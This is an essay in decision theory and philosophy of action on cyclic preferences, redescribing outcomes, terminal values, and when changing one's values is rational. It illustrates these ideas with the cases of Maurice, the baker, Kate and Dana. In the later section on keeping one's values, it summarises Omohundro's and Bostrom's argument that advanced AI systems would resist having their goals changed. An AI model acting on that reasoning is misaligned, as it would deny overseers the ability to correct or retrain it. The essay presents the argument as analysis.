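All three of his preferences follow from this ranking, so they no longer form a cycle. He can also choose when the agent offers everything at once. Staying at home would then mean turning down mountaineering, so he goes to Rome.

The new description removes the inconsistency, but Maurice will still accept all three swaps and lose money if he considers each offer as it comes. He gives up Rome for a comfortable week at home. Then the agent offers him mountaineering, which makes staying at home cowardly, and he pays to avoid that. The agent can make what Maurice has worse by making him an offer. A man who pays a blackmailer also loses money and gets nothing new for it, and nobody concludes that his preferences are inconsistent. So the money pump shows that Maurice is inconsistent only if we already know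 that the two ways of staying at home are the same to him.

### When redescription is harmless

Sometimes the finer description is plainly the right one. Mamou retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a friend lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and eats the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you politely take the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just pieces of fruit, but not if "taking the big apple and leaving her the small one" is an outcome of its own. Few people would call you irrational for caring about what you leave her.

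In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a visitor stays for tea at a friend's house rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice between tea and cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. She need not care which drinks or drugs she has turned down. She has learned something about her friend from the offer, and she now expects different things to happen if she stays. Her terminal values have not changed, but staying now serves them less well.

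Maurice could be like either the polite guest or the visitor. If he minds looking cowardly only because his friends would tease him, the two ways of staying at home have different results, and he distinguishes between them for instrumental reasons. If he would mind even if nobody heard about the offer, then not shrinking from a challenge is something he values for itself.

### Broome's dilemma

Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" If Maurice may divide one outcome into two whenever his preferences form a cycle, so may everybody else. Anyone could then avoid any cycle by describing each option together with the option they turned down to get it. Maurice's three holidays would become six outcomes, such as "Rome after turning down home". Each outcome can occur in only one of his three choices, so the choices have no outcome in common and cannot form a cycle. Ten holidays would become 90 outcomes,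 and no pattern of choices between pairs of holidays could violate transitivity.

Transitivity would still apply to some comparisons. Given Maurice's four-item ranking, for example, it requires him to prefer staying at home after turning down Rome over going mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home means turning down mountaineering. Broome concludes that if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, rationality puts no limit on their *practical* preferences, which are preferences between options they could actually face.

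He considers two ways of restoring the limit.

According to the principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Under the requirement of indifference, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but people must be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

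Suppose it is not rational to care about looking like a coward. Under the principle of individuation, staying at home is then a single outcome, so Maurice's preferences are cyclic again. Under the requirement of indifference, it is two outcomes that he ought to value equally, but he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom. He is therefore irrational under either rule. If it is rational to care about looking like a coward, he is not irrational under either rule. Broome at first leaves open whether Maurice is rational.

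But suppose Maurice's cousin has the same three preferences and explains that staying at home is worse when the agent has a moustache, as the one who sells mountaineering does. It seems absurd to accept this excuse. Broome thinks we can reject it only by saying that it is irrational to care whether one turned down a holiday from a man with a moustache. That would make a preference between two outcomes irrational in itself, even if it fits everything else the cousin wants, and a Humean believes that no preference can be irrational in that way. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

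A rule of instrumental rationality against choosing useless means has no force if people can turn any means into an end by saying so. If Broome is right, we can criticise the brother's choice of means only if we first rule that some things, such as giving a sick person a drug that does nothing, are not worth valuing for themselves.

### How a Humean can reply

Dreier writes in *Rational preference* that Humeanism has "very strong attractions", and he tries to save the moderate position. Mamou reports that Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about which alternative he is turning down. Maurice is rational if he does care, and irrational if he had never noticed the cycle or had noticed it and didn't care about the difference. We don't have to decide whether it is *rational* for him to care. Dreier's evidence would be how Maurice compares mountaineering with staying at home after turning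 down Rome, a choice he can never face in practice. If Maurice says that he would prefer to stay at home, his ranking is coherent.

This reply relies on a gap in Broome's argument. Any pattern of choices is rational for someone with the right values, but a person can make those choices without having those values. Every blunder in chess is a good move for a player who is trying to lose, yet most players who blunder are trying to win. Similarly, the brother makes a mistake if his only aim in giving penicillin is to save his sister, even though a man with other aims could do the same thing without making one. The cousin who talks about moustaches is irrational if he is making up an excuse.

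If the cousin is sincere, though, Dreier has to accept him as rational. That is odd, but no odder than the Humean view that someone can rationally destroy the world to avoid a scratch. The reply also works only for mentalists. Behaviourists think that preferences merely summarise behaviour, so they cannot appeal to what Maurice cares about beyond his choices, and Broome's dilemma seems to succeed against Humeans who hold this view.

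Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences make sense, yet she fails the test that Maurice passed because she doesn't rank staying at home after turning down Rome above skiing.

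The objection shows only that we must ask Mauricette about a different outcome. She distinguishes between two ways of visiting Rome, not two ways of staying at home. If we ask whether Rome is worse for her when she could have stayed at home, she says yes. Mamou expects this answer and replies that people would then have to check every such comparison before they could call themselves rational. But only people with an apparent cycle have anything to explain, and we need to ask them only about the outcomes in that cycle. With three options, there are at most six such outcomes.

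Mamou defends moderate Humeans in another way, arguing that anyone applying decision theory always starts from a description of the problem and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for instance, we assume that the bettor cares about the money and not about how pretty the ball is. Maurice can offer the three-outcome description or the four-outcome one, but he can't claim that both are complete. He is inconsistent only under the three-outcome description. Decision theory doesn't determine which description to use, and Mamou thinks Broome is wrong to expect moderate Humeanism to determine it.

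This defends decision theory better than it defends Humeanism, because something has to determine which description of an outcome is complete. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might succeed at that earlier stage, where the complete description is determined. If the answer is "whatever Maurice really cares about", it repeats Dreier's reply.

Mamou illustrates how much depends on the description with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants had to choose how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the options were 400 people dying for certain and a two-thirds chance of all 600 dying, most preferred the gamble. The two pairs of options are identical if only the number of deaths matters. Participants could deny that they were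 inconsistent by saying that being saved and not dying are different outcomes for them. By Dreier's test, we should show them the two versions side by side and ask whether the outcomes differ. Anyone who says they are the same and that they hadn't noticed was inconsistent.

The question remains in Jeffrey's theory, which gives every proposition a desirability. Suppose staying at home is worth 3 to Maurice if he doesn't look like a coward and 0 if he does, while Rome is worth 2 and mountaineering 1. If he thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, then "staying at home" has a desirability of 1.5, which is between Rome and mountaineering. But once the agent offers him mountaineering, he knows that staying at home would make him look like a coward, so he should use 0 rather than the average. As Mamou says, we still need to know whether he cares about looking like a coward.

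Many Humeans think that a person's utilities just summarize their preferences among gambles. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, points out that the theorems behind this view require the same outcome to appear as a prize in many different gambles. An outcome can't meet this requirement if it includes the choice that led to it. We can't offer Maurice a lottery ticket for "staying at home after a straight choice between home and mountaineering", because if he won it he wouldn't have made that choice.

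Humeans can avoid some of this trouble by describing outcomes by the features people care about rather than by the list of alternatives. "Staying at home and looking like a coward" *can* be a prize in a lottery, since a false rumour could make Maurice look like a coward even if nobody had offered him mountaineering. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people's preferences depend on the properties of the options. If so, we should divide an outcome only when its versions differ in some property the person cares about. We still have to find out which properties those are, but we can no longer make every pattern of choices consistent by dividing outcomes according to the alternatives.

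### Whether any preference is independent of belief

If the right description depends on what a person terminally values, we need a way to recognise terminal values. The economist Ken Binmore proposes a strict test. According to his *Aesop principle*, people's preferences, beliefs and views of what is feasible should be independent of one another. The fox in Aesop's fable violates this principle when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. On Bradley's reading, Binmore counts a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the person could learn would change it.

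Bradley objects that probably no preference passes this test. People want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy them enough to kill them. Even preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry depends on beliefs, because someone who learned that the chocolate contained poison would choose the strawberry.

Adding detail to the description of outcomes would save Binmore's test only if the description covered everything that anyone might learn, which would take a complete description of the world. Suppose the intrinsic preference is for chocolate ice cream that isn't poisoned over strawberry ice cream that isn't poisoned. The person may then learn that a friend badly wants the last scoop of chocolate, so we must add that nobody else wants it, and so on. A preference between complete descriptions of the world is not what people have in mind when they say that they like chocolate.

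Strohmaier and Messerli drop the requirement that terminal values survive all information. They call a preference fundamental if no other preference grounds or justifies it. One preference grounds another if having the second consists partly in having the first. In their example of the two lottery tickets, the preference for the winning ticket grounds the preference for the one on the left. The first preference also justifies the second, because it is a good answer to the question "why that one?"

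By this definition, two people can share all the same preferences and still differ in which are fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine one person who wants to obey God because she wants to do good and believes that God commands it, and another who wants to do good because he wants to obey God and shares her belief. As long as both keep that belief, they may make the same choices. If they became convinced that God had commanded something cruel, she would no longer have a reason to obey, but he would still want to obey and would have no reason to refuse.

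Strohmaier and Messerli assume that in a well-functioning mind, the preferences that ground another preference also justify it. But a preference can ground another without justifying it, as in the case of the stubborn brother. His wish to save his sister no longer justifies his preference for penicillin, because he knows that the drug is useless. If we went by justification alone, we would have to count this mistaken preference as fundamental, and so as a terminal value. It is better to go by grounding. If he still wants to give her the drug *in order to* save her, his preference is still grounded in his wish to save her, so it remains instrumental even though that wish doesn't justify it.

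### Why some preferences must be fundamental

One could take Bradley's point further and say that every preference rests on other preferences and beliefs, so that none is fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish this from a weaker claim, that people would have different preferences in different situations. They accept the weaker claim, because they think that fundamental preferences can change. They reject the stronger one with an argument about networks:

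1. Suppose that every preference rests on another.
2. Then if we trace any preference back, the chain either goes on forever or loops round to where it began.
3. It can't go on forever, because preferences are states of mind, and a human brain can store only a finite number of them.
4. It can't loop round, because a preference can't ground or justify itself, even by way of others.
5. So some preferences don't rest on any others.

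Someone with finite storage can still have infinitely many preferences. If she always prefers more money to less, she prefers $2 to $1, $3 to $2, and so on without end, but she can work out each of these preferences from a general preference for more money, which is a single item in the network. So the example doesn't produce an endless chain of justification.

The ban on loops is easier to dispute. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone who prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because he prefers thought to money. Asked why he prefers thought to money, he says that he prefers the career in philosophy. Two preferences that support only each other are hardly convincing. But a large set of preferences might support one another as the words in a crossword do, where each answer makes the ones that cross it more credible. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a similar view of justification.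 A crossword also has clues, however, and without them many different grids would fit together equally well. Likewise, preferences that only supported one another wouldn't explain why someone had this set rather than another equally coherent one.

Their other argument appeals to everyday life. A woman called Rory prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. She may have come to like it because she was happy reading a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* as a child. That would explain how she got the preference, but it isn't her reason for it. If she learned that she had really borrowed a new copy from the library, she would have no reason to stop liking the smell.

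The same distinction between causes and reasons explains how information can change a terminal value. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter saying that someone they love has died, and loses all interest in social events. In Strohmaier and Messerli's words, the letter changes "who they are". The information caused the change, but the person didn't reason from it to the conclusion that parties are no longer worth going to.

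Suppose instead the letter said that an old friend, the only reason this person went to parties, had moved abroad. The person would also stop going, but this time by reasoning from the news, since parties were a way to see the friend and the friend won't be there. We can often tell such cases apart by imagining a second letter that says the first was a mistake. If the friend hasn't moved, the wish to go to parties should come straight back. If the loved one turns out to be alive, the person will be overjoyed, but the old delight in company may return slowly or not at all.

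Neither preference for parties would be intrinsic under Binmore's test, since information ended both. But only the person who went to see the friend valued parties as a means.

### Explaining change with fixed tastes

Redescription can also turn apparent ends into means, the reverse of what the brother's defender does. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did this in their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"). They proposed that people's basic tastes never change and are the same for everyone. On their view, people who seem to acquire new tastes have found that different things now serve their old ones.

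People who start taking heroin come to want it more and more, which looks like a change in their preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli describe how Stigler and Becker explain addiction without such a change. In Stigler and Becker's account, the user ultimately wants a commodity called "euphoria", and heroin is an ingredient for producing it. They assume that each use makes euphoria more expensive to produce in the future, and that the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls very little when the cost rises. The user therefore takes more heroin to produce nearly as much euphoria.

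A heroin user's consumption can rise or fall without any change in their taste for euphoria. Suppose a user wants 10 units of euphoria a day, and one dose produces 10 units at first but only 5 after a year. Each unit then costs twice as much. If the user still wants 9 units at that price, they will take 1.8 doses, nearly twice as much as before. If their demand is elastic and they now want only 4 units, they will take 0.8 doses, less than before.

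Fashion works similarly. Many people liked jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s and later stopped liking them, although the jackets looked the same. Stigler and Becker suggest that people want style, as a way of standing out socially. On this view, shoulder pads were a means to style when they were new, and stopped being one when everybody had them. The wearer still wants style but has lost a means to it, like a driver who wants chocolate and learns that the shop has run out.

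According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the article led economists to largely stop discussing preference change, because they believed they could explain every case in this way.

The explanation of fashion is attractive because people seem to want to stand out, and because it predicts that they will abandon a style once it becomes common. The explanation of heroin is weaker. Heroin acts on the brain, and Strohmaier and Messerli argue that if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising for heavy use to leave all the fundamental ones unchanged. They say the same about brain damage and sleep deprivation, and about healthy changes such as growing up and pregnancy. Anyone who thinks that tastes never change has to explain why none of these things changes them, and Stigler and Becker don't offer an explanation.

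Stigler and Becker also claimed that no other approach was as general and powerful as theirs. But a model that lets tastes change can describe everything that a model with fixed tastes can, by keeping them fixed. The advantage of assuming fixed tastes must therefore be simplicity. Saying that tastes have changed explains little, because it could explain any puzzle. Bradley answers that the beliefs we would have to invent to keep tastes fixed may be just as arbitrary.

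The general strategy is to describe the alternatives finely enough that preferences among them never need to change, and then to treat every apparent change of preference as a response to new information. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, don't claim that this is impossible, but they object that it simplifies the theory by fixing tastes only at the expense of attributing an implausibly complicated mind to the agent. The agent would need beliefs and preferences about a greatly enlarged set of alternatives, and would have to revise those beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

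They propose that people's preferences depend on which properties of the alternatives matter to them at the time. In their terms, these properties are "motivationally salient". For example, someone who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food for its effect on health and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Their main illustration involves four cakes, which are sweet or not sweet, and healthy or unhealthy:

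| What is salient | How the person ranks the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes equally, then the other two equally |
| Health only | Both healthy cakes equally, then the other two equally |
| Neither | All four equally |

Suppose only sweetness is salient to a person at first, and later only health is. They at first prefer a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet, and later prefer the healthy one. They needn't have learned anything, because they may have known all along which cake was sweet and which was healthy.

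Yet this model also has a fixed element, because all four rankings follow from one underlying order of combinations of properties: both sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither. We could therefore say that the gallstones patient's terminal values have changed, or that the patient has had the same underlying order all along and now applies a different part of it.

Which description is better depends on what salience is, and Dietrich and List leave that question to psychologists. If salience is just attention, reminding the patient how good rich food tastes should make them want it again, and it seems wrong to say they had stopped valuing it. But if they remember the taste well and it no longer appeals to them, they have stopped valuing something they used to value for itself.

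## How a terminal value could rationally change

The gallstones patient may have stopped valuing rich food for itself, but because of illness rather than reasoning. Reasoning might change a terminal value in two ways. Someone could think about an end and revise it, or could see that having different values would serve their current ones.

### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about ways and means, not about ends. Some modern philosophers hold almost the opposite. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites a 1962 paper by Aurel Kolnai for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. A visit to a friend in hospital illustrates the view's appeal. Which bus goes there is a question of fact that a timetable can answer, but whether the visit is worth the whole afternoon depends on how much the visitor cares about the friend and about the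 other things they could do.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's phrase "toward the end", which describes what people deliberate about, has two meanings. It can mean a cause of some settled end, as a drug is a means to relieving pain. It can also mean a *constituent* of the end, something whose existence itself counts as wholly or partly achieving the end. When someone who wants an entertaining evening goes to a concert, listening to it is the entertainment, rather than a way to produce entertainment later. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thinks that working out what an end consists in is "an intellectual problem", among other things, and a job for practical wisdom.

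Suppose the retired baker wants a good life but has no clearer idea of what that would be. She can't yet look for means, because she doesn't know what would count as success. She asks herself what was good about her working life and decides it was using a skill for other people's benefit. She could still do that by opening a café, cooking at a food bank or teaching. Her back rules out the long days of a café, and she wants her afternoons free for her grandchildren. She also remembers enjoying the company of the teenagers who used to help on Saturdays. She ends up with the definite aim of teaching teenagers in her town to bake bread three mornings a week.

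Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this kind of step "specification" and distinguishes it from deduction and means-end reasoning. The baker didn't deduce her aim, because the idea of a good life doesn't imply anything about bread. She also didn't find a means to a good life, because for her the teaching would be part of that life. Richardson argues that people can specify their ends because ends don't have to be absolute rules covering every act. The baker's wish to be useful never committed her to doing every useful thing, so she can narrow it without contradicting herself.

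She could also have narrowed it badly. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, argues that people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily by choosing the version that best fits all their other ends. This explains why the baker's back and her grandchildren were relevant. The rule helps less when ends conflict, as *Ends in deliberation* (1994) assumes they do. If the food bank needed her much more than the teenagers did, but she would enjoy it much less, the rule wouldn't tell her which end should give way.

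Richardson anticipates the objection that this argument succeeds only verbally, because people might deliberate about ends without doing so rationally. Richardson also considers the more practical objection that ordinary people never deliberate as far as an ultimate end. Many people probably don't in a normal week, but retirement or a serious illness can force them to.

The baker may not have changed a terminal value. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, would say that she never deliberated about her final end. He points out that a man can think about which tie to wear with his suit without asking whether to wear the suit. Likewise, the baker never asked whether to want a good life.

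But "clarified" isn't quite right either if it means that she already had the answer, since she may have had no preference between teaching and the food bank until she thought about them. Strohmaier and Messerli count gaining a preference where there was none as a kind of preference change. Their example is someone who has no ranking of the films on a streaming service until they choose one. In this sense the baker's preferences did change, although she didn't give up anything she valued. A follower of Hume can accept this, because the baker's existing ends guided every step.

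We could learn more from what she does if the town closes her class. If she moves happily to the food bank, she valued teaching only as one way of being useful. If she would rather teach two stubborn teenagers in her kitchen than feed a hundred people, she has come to value teaching for itself. Specification explains how she came to teach the class, but not why she now values teaching this way.

### Williams on deliberating from existing motives

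Williams thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation can lead to it from the motives the person already has. His view is broader than instrumentalism because he understood both motives and deliberation broadly. He counted personal loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things as motives, along with desires. Deliberation includes finding means, but also arranging two aims so that there is time for both, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would count as an entertaining evening.

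Deliberation also includes imagination. Suppose the baker has always wanted a café. When she imagines the rotas, the accounts and the complaints in detail, she finds that she no longer wants one. When she imagines the class, she develops a new desire to teach. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* explains that, for Williams, what a person has reason to do is partly indeterminate, in part because imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. Two bakers with the same motives might imagine different things and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

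Whether her wish for a café changed depends on what we count as a wish. By Fehige's definition, she never wanted the café, because picturing it fully doesn't please her. She has only learned something about herself. But if she spent ten years saving for it, it is more natural to say that she wanted it and then stopped.

Williams can accept either description. His theory requires only that she start from what she already cares about, and this is its main limitation. If nothing in the madman's motives would lead him to give up his wish for nuclear war, however well he deliberated, Williams has to say that the madman has no reason to give it up, though we could still call him cruel or dangerous.

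### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test of existing desires. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, without anyone moralising at them. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and held that a desire that survives it is rational.

Suppose a man's parents praised him only when he came first at school, and he now badly wants to win at everything, including card games with his own children. He repeatedly thinks about where this wish came from, what winning these games has brought him, and how his children look when they lose. If the wish fades, it fails Brandt's test. His deliberation, unlike the baker's, has then clearly changed a terminal value, because he no longer wants to win for its own sake.

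The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* uses a smoking case to argue that Brandt's test fits badly with Hume's picture of the mind, in which only an impulse can resist an impulse. A 20-year-old strongly wants to start smoking. He knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 seems too far away to worry about. If facts and logic can extinguish his desire to smoke, they stop him without the help of any opposing desire, and they serve a desire he won't have for forty years. Hume could reply that picturing the cancer vividly frightens the young man now, and that this fear is a present passion.

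*Brandt's Instrumentalism* raises a more serious objection, that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. The process he describes weakens associations people picked up in childhood, so it may separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones without showing which are rational.

I think this is right, because the test can also destroy desires that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose a nurse vividly recalls, day after day, every patient she failed to save, until she no longer wants to help anyone. Everything she recalled was true and relevant, but she hasn't found any fault in wanting to help people. The facts caused the change without justifying it, as when news of a death ended someone's delight in parties. Brandt's test counts both her desire and that of the father at the card table as irrational, even though he seems to have improved and she has only worn herself out.

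The test might also pass desires that it ought to fail. Parfit's man could picture next Tuesday's agony every morning and still not care about it. Whether he would still not care is a psychological question, and it seems odd that the answer should determine whether his indifference is rational.

### Choosing something to live for

None of this explains how someone could rationally acquire an end they didn't have before. Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on surgery, trains for it, and comes to pursue it as an end in itself.

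Schmidtz calls Kate's wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves such an end by coming to have other ends. Schmidtz distinguishes Kate's reasons for *choosing* an end from her reasons for *pursuing* it, so she can choose surgery in order to have a career without pursuing it as a means to having one. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. Her wish to settle on a career also goes away once she has achieved it, but she still has her reasons for operating on people.

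A critic could insist that Kate's reason for choosing surgery must remain her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz replies that this is a psychological claim, and probably a false one. He may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it helped him get a university job, but he doubts that he would stop wanting to write after he retired.

Schmidtz also describes how people can compare possible ends before adopting one, by asking how well each would give them something to live for. Kate likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her a sense of being good at something. People who build model ships want intricate work and would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. A chess grandmaster may be entirely satisfied because chess has weakened his ability to care about anything else, and he might have had more to live for if he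 had chosen differently. When no option stands out, Schmidtz thinks it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it.

In his most ambitious model, no end is simply given. People want to survive, and having something to live for helps them survive, so they have reason to acquire final ends. Once they have those ends, survival becomes a means to pursuing them. Survival justifies Kate's past choice of surgery, but she now pursues surgery for its own sake, so it is still fundamental among her present preferences. Although the model looks circular, it therefore avoids the kind of loop that Strohmaier and Messerli reject, in which a preference ends up justifying itself.

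For the same reason, Schmidtz doesn't show that reason can judge ends in themselves. He says he is showing how final ends can be rational as choices, not "as ends per se". A bored young man might join a murderous movement and find that it gives him a sense of importance, a use for his talents and a demanding task. By Schmidtz's standards, he might have chosen well, unless some of his other ends counted against joining.

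People who decide to have children are often in Kate's position. Bostrom observes that someone may expect to love their child for its own sake, though they don't yet particularly care about the future child or even like children. He suggests that they might already want to become someone who cares about another person this way, or that they might want the experience and social role of a parent, which they can't have without the change in values.

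### Why it usually pays to keep one's values

Kate's new end filled a gap. When new values would compete with the old ones, we need a rule for deciding whether to adopt them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the standard one: a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better as a result, measured by its *current* utility function. If U is the agent's present utility function and U\* is the new one, the agent should change when:

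the sum over outcomes of P(*o* if it adopts U\*) × U(*o*) > the sum over outcomes of P(*o* if it keeps U) × U(*o*)

The agent uses its old utilities, U, to evaluate both keeping them and adopting new ones. The new utilities matter only because they affect what the agent will do and how others will treat it.

Suppose someone offers the brother a pill that would make him stop caring whether his sister lives. If he refuses it, he will give her penicillin, and she will live with probability 0.9. If he takes it, he won't give her the penicillin, and the probability will be 0.3. By his present values, taking the pill lowers his expected utility by 0.6, so he should refuse. He would be content after taking it, and if his new utility function assigned 1 to every outcome, he would be certain of getting 1. But that future utility is irrelevant to him now, because he wants his sister to live.

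In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems. A system that loved books would protect that goal, because if someone replaced it with the goal of burning books, the system would spend its whole future working against its current goal. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist even acquiring an interest in checkers, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls the tendency to preserve final goals *goal-content integrity*, and adds that it doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more.

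The rule has exceptions. Omohundro mentions a system whose utility function refers to itself, such as one that wants its stored utility function to be zero, and a system that saves memory by deleting parts of its utility function that it never expects to need. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal of becoming, for instance, more compassionate. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* also includes a very poor agent that might accept payment to care about a marketer's products, and a defeated one that might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

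People seem much less protective of their values than this reasoning suggests. Bostrom thinks this may often be because they don't know precisely what their values are. The baker wasn't threatening an established goal when she decided what a good life meant for her.

### A partner who can read motives

The most interesting exceptions arise when other people respond to what someone values. Suppose Dana and a partner each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and get the following payoffs:

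| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana cooperates** | 3 each | Dana 0, partner 4 |
| **Dana defects** | Dana 4, partner 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dana and her partner each get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

Now suppose that the partner chooses first, can read Dana's motives, and will cooperate only if Dana will reciprocate. If Dana cares only about her own payoff, she would respond to cooperation by defecting, since that would get her 4 rather than 3. Her partner sees this and defects, so Dana gets 1. Suppose instead that Dana comes to value returning cooperation, and that doing so is worth an extra 2 to her. Reciprocating is then worth 3 + 2 = 5 to her, more than the 4 she would get by defecting. Her partner sees this and cooperates, and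 Dana does too.

By her original, selfish values she now gets 3 instead of 1, so under the rule she should change. (The 5 doesn't count, because it includes a bonus that she doesn't yet care about.)

To get this result, she has to value reciprocity for its own sake, although she has a purely instrumental reason to start doing so. If she planned to reciprocate only to earn the 3, she would lose that motive as soon as her partner had cooperated, and her partner would foresee this.

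The partner also has to be good at reading her. Let *q* be the probability that the partner reads her motives correctly, and suppose that a partner who misreads them does the opposite. Then:

Expected payoff with selfish values = 1 × *q* + 4 × (1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*

Expected payoff with reciprocal values = 3 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

The two expected payoffs are equal when *q* is 0.6. If her partner is right nine times in ten, she expects 2.8 with reciprocal values and 1.3 with selfish ones. If her partner is only guessing, she does better by staying selfish, expecting 2.5 rather than 2.

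Miller and colleagues therefore say that most such changes require others to be able to observe the agent's utility function at least partly. They also point out that a good reputation can sometimes make a change in values unnecessary, because someone who expects to play again may keep a promise to benefit in future games. Dana also wouldn't need new values if she could sign a contract that fined her 2 for defecting.

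She should also consider how long the new values will last. With a partner who can't read motives and cooperates anyway, she loses 1 by reciprocating, because she gets 3 instead of 4. If she expects to meet one partner who can read her and more than two of these trusting ones, changing her values will leave her worse off overall by her present values.

### Macintosh's argument and Kavka's cases

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that it is rational to revise one's preferences in such cases. He holds that a set of preferences is rational only if having a different set wouldn't do more to bring about what the person now prefers. He imagines someone who has no marbles and wants as many as possible. The owner of a large collection, tired of guarding it, offers him five if he comes to want exactly five. If he keeps his desire for as many as possible, he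 gets none, so he has reason to change it even by the standard of what he now wants.

Macintosh applies the test to two puzzles devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In the toxin puzzle, someone will give you a million dollars tonight if you have by then come to want to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You don't have to drink it to get the money. But if your values stay as they are, you will see no point in drinking once you have been paid, so you can't want to do it now. If the money is worth 100 to you and the sickness is worth -1, keeping your values gets you 0, while coming to want the drink gets you 99.

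The other puzzle is about deterrence. Suppose a leader wants as few people as possible to die. An enemy attack would kill a million people, and retaliating would kill another million without saving anyone. The leader would therefore not retaliate, and the enemy, knowing this, will certainly attack. If the enemy saw that the leader had come to want revenge, the chance of an attack would fall to 5%, and the expected number of deaths would fall from a million to 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000. The change saves lives in expectation as long as it lowers the chance of an attack below one half.

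One objection is that nobody can satisfy a desire by losing it, because by the time they get what they wanted, they no longer want it. Macintosh answers with the example of life insurance. People buy it to keep their families out of poverty after they die, when they will have no desires at all. They want their families to be secure, and it is rational to bring this about even though they won't be there to enjoy it.

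Another objection is that someone who changed so much would no longer be the same person. Macintosh gives the example of Christ acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove to prevent an attack. He replies that people by nature change for reasons, as when they revise their beliefs in response to evidence. A change that someone makes because their own values recommend it is therefore quite unlike brainwashing. This reply seems more convincing for Dana than for Christ, but the rule could survive even if Macintosh were wrong, because a leader who cares only about how many people die should be willing to be replaced by someone more vengeful.

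### Whether people can change their values at will

The toxin puzzle also shows how hard it would be to follow Macintosh's advice. People normally come to want something when they see that it will get them something else they want. But in the puzzle, the reward is for *wanting* to drink the toxin, and actually drinking it gets you nothing more. Offering someone a million dollars to believe that the Earth is flat raises a similar difficulty, because the money isn't evidence that it is.

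Macintosh replies that a rational person's preferences would change automatically once they saw that the change would serve those preferences. He also points out that people who can't change their preferences directly may still be able to change them indirectly, by taking a pill, having hypnotherapy or spending time with the right people.

I doubt the first reply. Macintosh says that an aversion to the toxin can't block the change unless it is rational to keep that aversion. But this shows at most that the person *should* stop minding the toxin, not that they would. The second reply works better, especially when there is plenty of time. Schmidtz observes that people often grow gradually into loving someone or being devoted to their work. Dana could probably come to value reciprocity by spending a few years among people who do. But nobody could stop minding the toxin by tonight, unless there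 really were a pill.

### Acting on the new values

Suppose Dana has become someone who reciprocates, and her partner has cooperated. By her old values she was right to make this change, but by those same values she should now defect and take the 4. The deterrence case is much worse, because if the enemy attacks anyway, the leader will kill a million people, which is exactly the kind of act that was wrong by the leader's original values.

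David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act makes things worse by the agent's own standards. Macintosh notes that many people find this implausible, and claims that his own argument doesn't need it. Once Dana values reciprocity, cooperating is the best choice by her present values, so she doesn't have to act against them to carry out an earlier plan.

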